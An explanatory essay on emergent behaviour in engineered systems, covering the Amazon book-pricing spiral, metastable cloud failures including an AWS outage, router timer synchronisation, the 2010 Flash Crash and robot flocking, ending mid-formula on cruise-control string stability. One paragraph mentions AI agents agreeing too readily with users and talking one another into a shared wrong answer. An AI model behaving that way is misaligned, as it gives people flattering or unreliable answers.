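# Emergent Behaviour in Complex Autonomous Systems and How to Detect It

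## What emergent behaviour means in an engineered system

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and that nobody wrote into any one of them. A flock of birds, for example, has a shape and turns together, although no bird carries a plan of the flock. The same thing happens in engineered systems with many self-directing parts, such as networks of servers, fleets of robots, cars in traffic and groups of AI agents (language models that act through tools over many steps to carry out a task). Engineers often want emergent behaviour, as in an aircraft, which can fly only when its wings, engines and controls work together. But parts can also combine to produce behaviour nobody wanted, and inspecting each part by itself may not reveal the problem.

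The word "emergence" came into engineering from philosophy. Simons traces that history and finds that neither philosophers nor engineers are close to agreeing on what emergence is. It therefore helps to test each definition against one case small enough to work through by hand.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the prices over the following days and working out how the two sellers set them. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's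 new one. Both were evidently using pricing software.

One full round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, and after *n* rounds the price is the starting price times 1.2684ⁿ. At one round a day, it doubles roughly every three days. The formula closely matches the record. Eight rounds after the price of $3,536,675.57 that Eisen noted early on, it gives about $23.7 million, and the actual peak on April 18 was $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times the other. If the climb had started near that level and kept the same pace, it would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak, so it had probably been going on for weeks before anyone noticed.

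Both rules make ordinary business sense. Eisen guesses that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. He guesses that bordeebook owned none, relied on its good ratings to attract buyers, and needed a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere if an order came in. He could not confirm either motive.

Each pricing program is a *component*, a part of the system with its own rules. Together they form a *feedback loop*, a chain of effects in which a component's output changes its own later input. Here, bordeebook's price sets profnath's, which then sets bordeebook's next price. Whether prices rise or fall depends on the product of the two multipliers, which neither program contains. If bordeebook had used 1.001 instead of 1.27, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

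The *interaction-off test* checks whether a behaviour disappears when the components can no longer affect one another. If we hold profnath's price at $100, bordeebook's program lists the book at $127.06 and leaves it there. If we hold bordeebook's price at $127.06, profnath's program settles at $126.84. The prices no longer climb, though both programs are running exactly as before. On a live system this test takes a careful experiment, but here we can do it with arithmetic.

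### The main definitions, tried on the case

The test turns a definition from systems engineering into a procedure. In *Designing Complex Systems*, Aslaksen (2016) treats a system as a set of interacting elements and calls a property emergent if it disappears when the interactions are inhibited. The price spiral is emergent by this definition, but the total weight of a robot fleet is not, because one can weigh the robots separately and add up the results. The definition is broad enough to include intended behaviour, such as a clock's timekeeping, which stops when someone takes the gears apart.

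Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues give a stricter definition in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a chapter on networks of independent machines that sense and act on the physical world. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if and only if it is "of a new kind" compared with what the parts show in isolation, meaning that the concepts needed to explain it are missing from the world of the isolated parts. The spiral fits this a little awkwardly, because each program already has the concept of a price, although neither has a price that grows without end by itself. The chapter accepts "halting forever" as a new kind of thing in deadlock, where two programs wait for each other forever, because a single program running alone never does it. By the same reasoning the spiral is emergent, but how new a thing must be to count as a new kind remains a matter of judgement.

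Software engineers often use a looser definition. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, describes emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour in systems that is "not easily predictable from the behavior of their components". Anyone who knew both booksellers' multipliers could easily have predicted the spiral, but nobody could have predicted it from one multiplier alone. Neither bookseller is likely to have seen the other's rule, so the outcome was hard for both of them to predict. Mogul's definition suits engineers, who usually know their own part of a system well and the rest badly, but it makes whether a behaviour counts as emergent depend on what they happen to know.

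Philosophers classify emergence by whether one could work out the behaviour of the whole from full knowledge of the parts. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* reports the philosopher Mark Bedau's definition of *weak emergence* as behaviour that one can derive from the parts and their rules, but only by simulation. Strictly, the price spiral fails this test, because the formula above gives the price after fifty rounds without computing the previous forty-nine. At most it is what Bedau calls *nominal* emergence, a property of the whole that no part could have. A better example of weak emergence is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive and a live cell survives with two or three. One pattern, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Nothing in the rules describes movement, and the ordinary way to discover the glider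 is to run them. Real markets are more like the Game of Life than like the two booksellers. Eisen remarks that stranger things could happen with more than two sellers. Once several programs react at irregular times, with thresholds and price limits, a simple formula is unlikely to predict the price.

*Strong emergence* is behaviour that nobody could derive even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Whether it exists is controversial. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, notes that the philosopher David Chalmers accepts only one example, consciousness. Computer systems are unlikely to show it, because their behaviour comes from machines carrying out their rules, and a complete copy given the same inputs and timing should behave the same way. The philosophical debate also focuses on other cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's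 *Emergent Properties* excludes manufactured things from its discussion.

Engineers have borrowed the words "weak" and "strong" and changed their meanings. *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of a simulated rescue vessel for the Norwegian company Kongsberg, distinguishes the two by how a simulator behaves on repeated runs. Under that definition, a timing fault that froze the simulated vessel on one run in fifty, for no reason anyone could find, would be strong emergence. For Chalmers, it would be a fault that had not yet been traced. *Emergence* (Adcock, Jackson and colleagues), an article in the systems engineers' shared reference work, uses "strong" to mean unexpected, so the label given to the same price spiral depends on which of the three usages is followed.

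| Usage | "Weak" | "Strong" | The price spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Derivable from the parts, but only by simulation | Not derivable even in principle | Neither, since a formula gives it |
| Haugen and colleagues | Simulation reproduces it consistently | Simulation reproduces it inconsistently, with no explanation | Weak |
| Adcock and colleagues | Expected, and wanted or at least allowed for | Unexpected until a simulation, a test or live operation shows it | Strong |

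An engineering report that rules out "strong emergence" may therefore be ruling out any of three different things. The philosophers' distinction is useful in practice because it bears on whether running a model of the system could reveal the behaviour at all. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have the philosophers' meanings unless labelled otherwise.

### Sorting by feedback, and by who knows

Fromm, a computer scientist writing about multi-agent systems (in which several robots or programs act in a shared environment), thought emergence could not be defined precisely and proposed classifying it by feedback.

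- **Type I, nominal.** Nothing flows back from the whole to the parts. The type includes designed machines such as clocks, and also avalanches and chain reactions, where one part sets off the next.
- **Type II, weak.** The parts create a pattern and the pattern acts back on the parts. Damping feedback gives stable patterns such as flocks and ant trails. Amplifying feedback gives unstable ones, such as fads and price bubbles.
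- **Type III, multiple.** Many feedback loops, amplifying and damping, run together, often with learning. Stock markets and ecosystems belong here.
- **Type IV, strong.** Nobody could reduce the behaviour to the parts, even in principle.

The booksellers' case could fit either Type I or Type II. Their two programs react directly to each other, which looks like the feedback between equals that Fromm assigns to Type I. The runaway price looks like the amplifying form of Type II, where he puts the inflation in which wages and prices push each other up. The choice depends on whether two listings on a web page count as a "market" at a level above the sellers. The scheme is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for classifying the case, since a search for amplifying loops leads to the multipliers under either type.

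A second way to classify emergent behaviour depends on what the people involved expect or know. Kopetz and colleagues classify behaviour as expected or unexpected, and as beneficial or detrimental. *Detecting emergence in engineered systems*, a literature review by Haugen, Skeie and colleagues (2023), uses nearly the same grid, with known or unknown and positive or negative. Expected, beneficial behaviour is what designers set out to build, while unexpected benefits are luck. Known harms have known remedies, so accidents come from behaviour that is both unknown and harmful.

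A behaviour can move from one cell to another because people come to understand it better, even though the behaviour itself stays the same. Kopetz and colleagues give the history of deadlock as an example. In a seat reservation system, one kind of process might lock the payment record and then the seat, while another locks the seat and then the payment record. Any number of processes of one kind can run together without trouble. If both kinds run together, sooner or later one process holds the payment record and waits for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the payment record, so neither can continue. Operators of early computers that ran several programs at once saw their machines halt in this way and could not explain it. A full explanation came around 1970, and students now learn the standard ways to prevent deadlock.

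### Emergent, or only unexpected?

Deadlock was mysterious in 1965 and later became a textbook exercise, so perhaps "emergent" only ever meant "not yet understood". In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asks whether system failures that nobody predicted from the components are "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers that they are probably just unexpected. Weak emergence looks to him like another name for behaviour that current theories fail to explain. Traffic jams, for example, seem emergent until someone adds to the model the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake and has to brake. Jams then follow from the rules, and more refined models even predict phantom jams, which are waves of stopped traffic with no obstruction at the front. On this view, the spiral was emergent on the day of the first Amazon search but no longer emergent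 within the week, once Eisen knew both multipliers.

Rushby still thinks it may be useful in complicated settings to treat such failures as a separate kind, and he describes two ways that components which each work correctly can fail together. One is a missing requirement: the engineers verified everything they thought to ask for, but the system broke a condition that nobody had written down. The other is an overlooked interaction. Components A and B together deliver property P, and A and C together deliver property Q, but when all three are connected, C disrupts the interaction between A and B, and P fails even though A and B both behave correctly. Rushby gives this as the reason why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. The booksellers' case involved both kinds of failure. Apparently nobody had required the price to stay within reason, and nobody had considered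 a rival whose program was also following prices.

Other writers go further than Rushby and make the observer part of the concept. Axelsson points out that surprise wears off, and that how hard a behaviour is to deduce depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. He prefers to ask how emergent a behaviour is, and for whom, rather than classify it as emergent or not. Haugen, Muller and Kokkula (2024), in *A Procedure for Exploring Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior in Complex Systems*, likewise accept that people with different experience will place the same behaviour at different points on a scale of emergence.

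*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which six evenly spaced objects move round a circle at constant speed, and an observer knows every position at every moment. If the objects are fixed to a merry-go-round, they count as one object and there is no emergence. If one outside force moves them as separate bodies, the emergence is nominal. If they are robots with one-bit sensors, each turning one way when it sees another robot ahead and the other way when it sees none, they form a ring under suitable conditions, and the emergence is weak. They might also be running a controller designed to make them circle a target at even spacing. The tracks are identical in all four cases. Vega and Nowzari conclude that the classification depends on what the observer knows or believes about the hidden workings, so two people watching the same system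 at the same moment can disagree about whether anything has emerged. The same problem affects statistical measures of emergence to the extent that they use only recorded tracks.

This argument makes two claims, and the weaker one is that emergence depends on what the observer knows. The interaction-off test answers it, because the result is the same for an expert and a novice. The price spiral stops when either price is held fixed, and this was as true on the first day as it was after Eisen had worked out the cause. Kopetz and colleagues similarly reject surprise as a criterion because it would make emergence a relation between the system and a particular person.

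The test also helps with the six objects, because the two observers can intervene when they cannot settle the question by watching. If they remove five of the separate bodies, the outside force still carries the sixth round the same circle. If they block the sensors of the one-bit robots, each robot turns steadily in one direction and drives its own loop, and no common ring forms. A robot with the purpose-built controller, cut off from its neighbours, should keep circling its target but lose the even spacing. In that system, the spacing depends on interaction but the circling does not, which no amount of position data would have shown.

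The other claim, that emergence depends on how the observer *describes* the system, stands. Aslaksen defines emergent properties as existing only relative to a description of an object as interacting elements, so an object described as a single element has none. If both pricing programs are described as one element, rising prices are simply that element's behaviour. Ryan (2007) reaches a related position in *Emergence Is Coupled to Scope, Not Level*, treating emergent properties as a difference between global and local structure, so it matters how much of the system the observer includes. An investigator has to specify the components, which links between them count, and the *observable*, meaning the quantity to record. People can state these choices in advance and argue about them, and once they have settled them, two investigators with very different knowledge should get the same result.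 Axelsson would add that engineers lose little by accepting the observer's role, because every engineered system has people whose purposes decide which effects matter.

So the answer to Rushby's question can be "both". In 2011 the spiral was emergent and unexpected. Someone who set up the same two rules today as a classroom demonstration would expect the spiral, but it would still be emergent.

### Errors, failures and habits that belong to one component

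A positive result from the interaction-off test is not enough to show that a behaviour is emergent. Suppose a thermometer program reports Fahrenheit values as Celsius, and a heating controller that relies on it lets a building freeze. Cutting the link makes the controller behave properly again, so the freezing depends on an interaction. But the cause is an ordinary coding error that anyone testing the thermometer program alone would find. The freezing therefore fails the second half of the definition, which requires that the behaviour not be written into any one part. In the booksellers' case, testing either program alone would have shown a sensible price.

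Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check, and a price ceiling in either one would have halted the climb. The missing ceiling could be called a bug, but this only identifies a place to repair the system, not the source of the behaviour. The same program, still without a ceiling, would have done no harm for years against a rival with a fixed price.

In a *component failure*, a part stops doing what its own specification requires, as when a disk dies or a sensor sticks. Component failures and emergent behaviour often occur in the same incident, and distinguishing them takes some care. Kopetz and colleagues describe an industrial plant in which one serious fault triggers many alarm messages, which congest the network and delay acknowledgements. The alarm software treats a late acknowledgement as a lost message and sends the alarm again, adding to the congestion until the network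 may collapse. The original fault is a component failure, but the collapse is emergent because every sender is following its protocol correctly. Replacing the faulty part would not remove the loop of delays and repeated alarms that caused the collapse.

The last related meaning of "emergent" is specific to machine learning. Researchers often use the word for abilities or habits that no programmer put into a trained model, such as agreeing too readily with whoever is talking to it. The word may be apt if the components are the model's internal units. It is misleading in a system whose components are whole AI agents, because the model has the same habit when it runs by itself. The distinction determines where to look for a remedy. If one agent gives way to a user under slight pressure, the place to look is the model and its training. But ten agents built on that model might also talk one another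 into an answer that each of them rejects when asked alone. Their readiness to agree still comes from the model, but the shared wrong answer comes from their interaction, so tests of the model by itself could miss it.

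## How ordinary software produces behaviour nobody programmed

Neither bookseller's program was broken, but together they produced a $23 million price. Larger software systems fail in much the same way, with more serious consequences. In cloud services, programs that retry failed requests can keep a service down for hours after the original fault has gone. Timers on separate machines can gradually synchronise until all the machines send data at once. Trading programs at different firms can together push a market down within minutes.

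### Overload that outlasts its cause

A *metastable failure* is a bad state that a system's own feedback sustains after the event that triggered it has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web application that sends requests to a database, which can answer 300 a second. The application retries each failed request once, which is usually sensible because many network faults are brief.

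In the worst case, every request fails and the application retries all of them, so the database receives twice as many requests as users sent. If users send fewer than 150 requests a second, the doubled load is under 300, so the database clears its backlog, answers arrive on time again, and the retries stop. If users send between 150 and 300, the system runs well as long as nothing disturbs it, but the database could not handle the doubled load.

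Suppose users are sending 280 requests a second when the network fails for a few seconds. When it recovers, delayed requests and retries arrive together and the database falls behind. Its responses take longer than the application waits, so the application counts them as failures and sends the requests again. The load rises to 560 requests a second, the backlog grows by 260 every second, and every response arrives too late. The overload continues even though the network is healthy and users are sending no more requests than before. To end it, operators have to reduce the users' load to below 150 requests a second or stop the retries. Stopping the retries is also the interaction-off test. Without them, the database receives 280 requests a second and catches up.

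This arithmetic assumes that every request fails once the database falls behind. Suppose instead that the database instantly rejected whatever it could not handle and answered 300 requests a second on time. At a load of 560, about 54% of requests would succeed, and only 130 of the 280 original requests would need a retry. The load would fall to 410 in the next round, then to 355, 323 and 300, and the overload would end. Retries alone therefore do not sustain the overload, which lasts because the database uses its capacity on requests that the application has already given up on.

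Operators run services in the vulnerable range on purpose, because staying below 150 requests a second would leave half the database's capacity unused. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the same database, which can handle 300 requests a second, can support a service that receives 3,000. If the cache then fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Huang and colleagues also found that vulnerability is a matter of degree, since whether a system fails depends on the size and duration of the disturbance.

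Bronson and colleagues took their examples from years of running large systems but did not count cases. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, to which they added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations and include at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade. One failure at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. At Twitter, the loop ran through garbage collection, which routinely frees memory, and it used up capacity instead of adding requests. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, helped trigger about 45% of the public cases, and surges in load helped trigger about 35%.

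These figures come from incidents serious enough for a company to publish a report. The reports often leave out details, and Huang and colleagues mark several of their cases as only plausible. The survey is good evidence that the pattern occurs in very different organisations and can do great damage, but it cannot show what share of all outages are metastable. The pattern also occurs outside cloud computing. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

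### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, services in AWS's Northern Virginia region began to fail, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives enough detail to distinguish the coding error that started the disruption from the self-sustaining failure that followed.

The trouble began at 11:48 pm in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. One AWS program regularly creates a new plan of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, write the latest plan into the directory. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address,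 another Enactor had written a much newer plan there, and the slow one overwrote it with its older plan. The faster Enactor then ran its clean-up routine, which deleted very old plans, including the one the slow Enactor had just put into use. This emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the directory in a state that no Enactor could repair.

This part was a plain software error called a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two programs acts first. It took two Enactors to produce it, so it would pass the interaction-off test, and a test of one Enactor by itself would probably have missed it. But the mistake is in the Enactor's own code, which relied on a check that could be out of date by the time the program wrote its plan. AWS could correct it there and said it would. The record stayed empty because the automation could not fix it, not because of a feedback loop, and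 engineers had restored it by 2:25 am.

The failure that followed in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, was self-sustaining. A manager program holds a lease on each physical machine and has to check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the first outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager began to re-establish them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, which kept it long enough to cause more timeouts.

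AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". It closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the manager still could not make progress after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 am all the leases were back, about three hours after the original fault ended.

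The trouble later that morning is harder to classify. New servers came into use before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy servers failed their health checks. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, removed machines from service after one check and restored them after the next. This switching put more load on the health-check system, which slowed down and triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. The loop clearly made matters worse. But network settings were still arriving late when engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36 am, so it is impossible to tell from the timeline whether the loop would have continued without the delay.

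### Loops among parts that each recover alone

Overload is the visible symptom in both the retry example and EC2, and most work on metastable failures has defined them by it. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the cause is a loop among components that would each recover if left alone.

They give each component a *potential*, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. The component's own actions never increase it. For a server that can handle *s* requests per step and has *Q* waiting, the potential is max(0, *Q* − *s*). For the program that sends the requests, it is the number of unanswered requests above some cutoff. Both potentials fall to zero under reasonable conditions. The server's does so if fewer than *s* requests arrive per step, and the sender's does so if useful answers come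 in faster than new requests.

A *metastable fault* is a cycle of such components in which each can act in a way that either raises the next one's potential or fails to lower it when it is above zero. With retries, the sender adds to the server's queue when answers are missing. The server works through its queue, but much of that work goes to repeats of requests it has already answered, which doesn't shorten the sender's list. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, no metastable failure can happen without such a cycle. However, a system can contain the cycle and never fail, because whether it fails also depends on the order in which it does its work.

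A simulation of the retry loop shows that the order in which a server answers requests can determine whether it recovers from a surge. The server handles 35 requests per step, users send 30, and the sender repeats any unanswered request every four steps. A small surge passes, but a larger one leaves a backlog that grows without limit. According to the analysis, the server can avoid this without any change in capacity or users by answering original requests before retries.

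In the overload account, extra work and lost capacity are two kinds of sustaining effect, and retries count as extra work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reply that in a retry loop, extra work and lost capacity cause each other. The database calculation supports them, since the loop died out as soon as the database stopped doing useless work. Their account also affects the choice of remedy, because shedding load, the usual response, relieves the overload without changing the cycle or the order in which work is done.

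They also think that engineers who look only for overload will miss some metastable failures. Their main example comes from a large commercial gaming platform, where a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Servers reported to it regularly, and if one stopped reporting, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest had too much work and missed their reports. The manager put them to sleep at once, but waking their replacements took longer. In the meantime even fewer servers were active, so more of them missed reports. Once awake, the replacements faced the same excessive load and stopped reporting too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines had recovered.

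Overloaded servers are still a link in that chain, but the case shows that an engineer watching response times might not recognise the failure, because the most noticeable symptom was the fluctuating number of servers. The method is at an early stage. Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied it to a model of the cluster manager about 250 lines long, and it requires a designer to find a suitable potential for every component. Other researchers try to predict such failures using performance models of a service, as Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) do in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*.

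### Timers that fall into step

Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that earlier studies of metastable failure overlooked several published cases. One appears in Floyd and Jacobson's *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994) and concerns routers, the machines that pass data between networks. Routers regularly send each other messages about the routes they know, typically at fixed intervals of between 30 seconds and three minutes. Floyd and Jacobson showed why routers that start at different moments can end up sending these messages at the same time. Network designers had usually assumed that the messages would be spread evenly over time. Floyd and Jacobson began investigating in 1988, when routers at their laboratory in Berkeley restarted after a failure and within hours were all sending their messages together.

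In their model, a router restarts its timer only after it has sent its own message and handled any that arrived in the meantime. Each message takes 0.11 seconds to handle, and the timer then runs for about 121 seconds. Suppose router A's timer runs out, and router B's runs out 0.05 seconds later, while A is still busy. Each router now has two messages to handle, its own and the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began and restart their timers at the same moment, so they are now synchronized.

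A group of synchronised routers absorbs others because its cycle is longer than theirs. Ten synchronised routers must process ten messages before they restart their timers, so their cycle is about 0.9 seconds longer than a single router's. In every round, the group falls further behind the single routers, overlaps with some of them and absorbs them. As the group grows, it falls behind faster and overlaps with more routers.

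Small random variations in the timers work against this. If one router's timer runs out more than 0.11 seconds before the others', it finishes before their messages arrive and leaves the group. In one simulation of 20 routers, with timers varying by up to 0.1 seconds either way, all 20 were in step within about a day. In a second run with the same settings but different random numbers, the routers formed groups of up to five, which broke up again.

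The change from one regime to the other is abrupt. In Floyd and Jacobson's mathematical model of the largest group, adding a single router turns a network that is almost always unsynchronised into one that is almost always synchronised. This happened at 9 routers with random variation of 0.11 seconds, and at 22 with variation of 0.3 seconds. They warn that the model is better at explaining the jump than at predicting where it will occur. Because the change is so abrupt, a test with eight routers could look entirely healthy and give no sign that a ninth would synchronise the network.

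Preventing synchronisation takes more random delay than one might expect. Floyd and Jacobson found that, over a wide range of conditions, groups break up quickly if each timer varies by at least ten times the time it takes to handle a message. For the routers in the example, this means 1.1 seconds either way. A simpler rule is to choose every interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal period, which should remove synchronisation under any conditions. The standard for BGP, a protocol routers use to exchange routes, includes a milder version of this remedy. According to the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.2.3.3 Jitter*, routers are to multiply certain timers by a random factor that can be as low as 0.75.

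Designers could also restart each router's timer the moment it runs out, whatever else the router is doing. The routers would then no longer affect each other's timing, so groups would not form. But if a power failure made all the routers start together, they would stay synchronized, whereas random delay would separate them.

The evidence that synchronisation harmed real networks is weaker than the evidence that it happened. In 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent test messages from Berkeley to MIT and lost at least 3% of them at any time of day, in bursts 90 seconds apart. Engineers traced the losses to routers that could not forward other traffic while they handled large routing updates. Nobody established whether those routers were synchronised. The routers at Berkeley in 1988 were synchronised, but Floyd and Jacobson report no damage as a result.

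Synchronised timers can also prolong an overload. Floyd and Jacobson describe an early version of the Sprite operating system in which client machines checked with a file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure or a busy spell, many clients ran their recovery steps at the same time, which substantially delayed recovery.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Router makers can agree on a standard and change their timers, but trading firms keep their programs secret from competitors, so each firm knows only its own rule, like the two booksellers. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and soon recovered much of the loss. The fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010).

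Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their explanation on 30 September 2010 (the main document in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). They found that a large investor, which the press named as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Its target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

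High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and keep very little, were among the first buyers. They soon sold the contracts on, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although few buyers wanted to hold the contracts. Other traders, who profit from price gaps between futures and shares, spread the fall to the stock market, where buyers for many individual shares also disappeared.

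As in the booksellers' case, a multiplier determines whether the selling program could have accelerated itself. Suppose that each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, counting the first sale. Each sale then adds *k* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09*k* more contracts in the next minute. Its sales grow by themselves only if *k* is above about 11. With a smaller *k*, the program still speeds up whenever other people trade more, but its sales shrink if they stop.

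The regulators' account met objections at once. CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, replied that the 75,000 contracts were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). It added that the market had clearly been falling before the order began. Euromoney's *Securities trading* found several market participants who did not believe that the sale had caused the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) read the report as showing "no one culprit". He noted that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the program started. In 2015 US prosecutors alleged that the London trader Navinder Sarao had also contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to placing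 large orders that he meant to cancel.

Much of this dispute is about what triggered the fall, and the case for feedback does not depend on settling it. CME's percentages are a fair argument against blaming one seller for the whole fall. They are weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because a small disturbance can do great harm in a system that is already vulnerable, as the database was at 280 requests a second.

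*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed E-Mini trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed, did not cause the crash, because they traded on 6 May in the same way as on the three days before. This is good evidence that their programs did not malfunction, but their trading could still have contributed to the fall, since rules that are harmless in a calm market can do damage when a large seller is reacting to volume. Bordeebook's program also followed its usual rule on the day its price reached $23 million.

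Nobody can rerun that afternoon without the large order or without the high-frequency traders. The closest thing to an interaction-off test was a pause imposed by the exchange's own safeguard, which IFM (2011) describes. At 2:45:28 pm it stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no order could execute. The E-Mini was then at its lowest price of the day, and it rose once trading resumed. One would expect this if rapid trading between programs had been driving the price down. But the pause also gave buyers time to notice how cheap the contracts had become, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover.

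## Robots and vehicles that behave differently in groups

Robots and cars affect one another mostly by taking up space, whereas trading programs do so through prices. When one robot or car moves, its neighbours have to respond. Engineers sometimes use this to coordinate swarms of simple robots. Each robot reacts only to the few others near it, yet the swarm can spread out over a field or gather in one place without a leader. The same kind of local reaction can also cause a traffic jam after one car brakes lightly.

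### Flocking from three rules

The best-known example of wanted emergence comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, looked for a way to animate a flock without scripting the path of every bird. He gave each simulated bird three rules:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby birds.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Move towards their centre.

According to SIGGRAPH's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, a teaching page about the method, each rule produces a request for acceleration, and the program weights the requests by priority and averages them. The third rule uses the centre of a bird's neighbours because the bird cannot see the whole flock. A bird in the middle has neighbours on every side, so the rule barely moves it, but a bird at the edge is clearly pulled inwards. When the flock meets a pillar, some birds go left with their neighbours and others go right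 with theirs, so the flock divides, although none of the three rules specifies this.

Designers of robot swarms write rules for one robot, copy them to all the others and hope that the group produces a particular result. Vega and Nowzari compare a flock of starlings with a drone light show in which 400 drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call both of them swarms, while biologists tend to accept only the starlings. In a typical light show, software works out every drone's path beforehand, so anyone can check the picture by opening the file that contains it.

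Vega and Nowzari define a group behaviour as a label that applies when certain measurements of the whole group fall within a chosen range. For "milling", in which robots circle together, the average speed must be above zero and every robot must be equally far from the group's centre. An observer calculates these measurements, and neither appears in the program of the ring-forming robots with one-bit sensors.

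A code reviewer can therefore confirm that each robot matches its neighbours' speed, but not that the group will stay together, because that also depends on how many robots there are, how far they can see and what is in their way. If a flock of robots that can see five metres splits around a pillar, the two halves soon see each other again and rejoin. If the same flock, running the same program, splits around a warehouse, the halves may come out too far apart to see each other and remain two flocks, because none of the three rules tells either half to look for the other.

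Formal verification can prove some properties of a swarm in advance, and automated search can find behaviours that nobody thought to look for. Vega and Nowzari's claim that the only way to know what will emerge is to "press play and find out" is therefore slightly too strong. But both verification and search have to examine the whole group.

### A dip in speed that grows from car to car

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when necessary to keep a gap behind the car in front. A line of such cars is *string stable* if a disturbance in speed does not grow from one car to the next at any frequency, from a quick dab on the brakes to a slow drift up and down.

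Suppose each car amplifies a dip in speed by a factor of 1.1. If the first car slows by 2 m/s, the next slows by 2.2 m/s and the one after that by 2.42 m/s. The tenth follower slows by 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 m/s, and the twentieth by about 13.5 m/s. In traffic moving at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the twenty-seventh follower would have to stop, if the factor still held for such a large dip. With a factor of 0.9, the tenth follower would slow by only about 0.7 m/s.

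The arithmetic is the same as in the booksellers' example, with cars in place of rounds. In both cases, nothing looks wrong from inside a single component. A driver whose car slows by 2.2 m/s when the car ahead slows by 2 m/s would probably not notice anything odd.

To find the factor for a real car, engineers need a model of how it follows. A common one sets the car's acceleration to

k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(v₀ − v)

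where *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *v*₀ is that car's speed and *v* is the follower's own. The controller aims for a gap of *η* metres plus the distance the car covers in *h* seconds. The gain *k*₁ determines how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap, and *k*₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed.

If the leader's speed oscillates at frequency *ω*, the follower's will too, and the *transfer function* Γ gives the size and timing of the follower's oscillation relative to the leader's. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, give a formula for it, which for this model becomes

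Γ(jω) = (k₁ + jωk₂) / (k₁ − ω² + jω(k₂ + k₁h))

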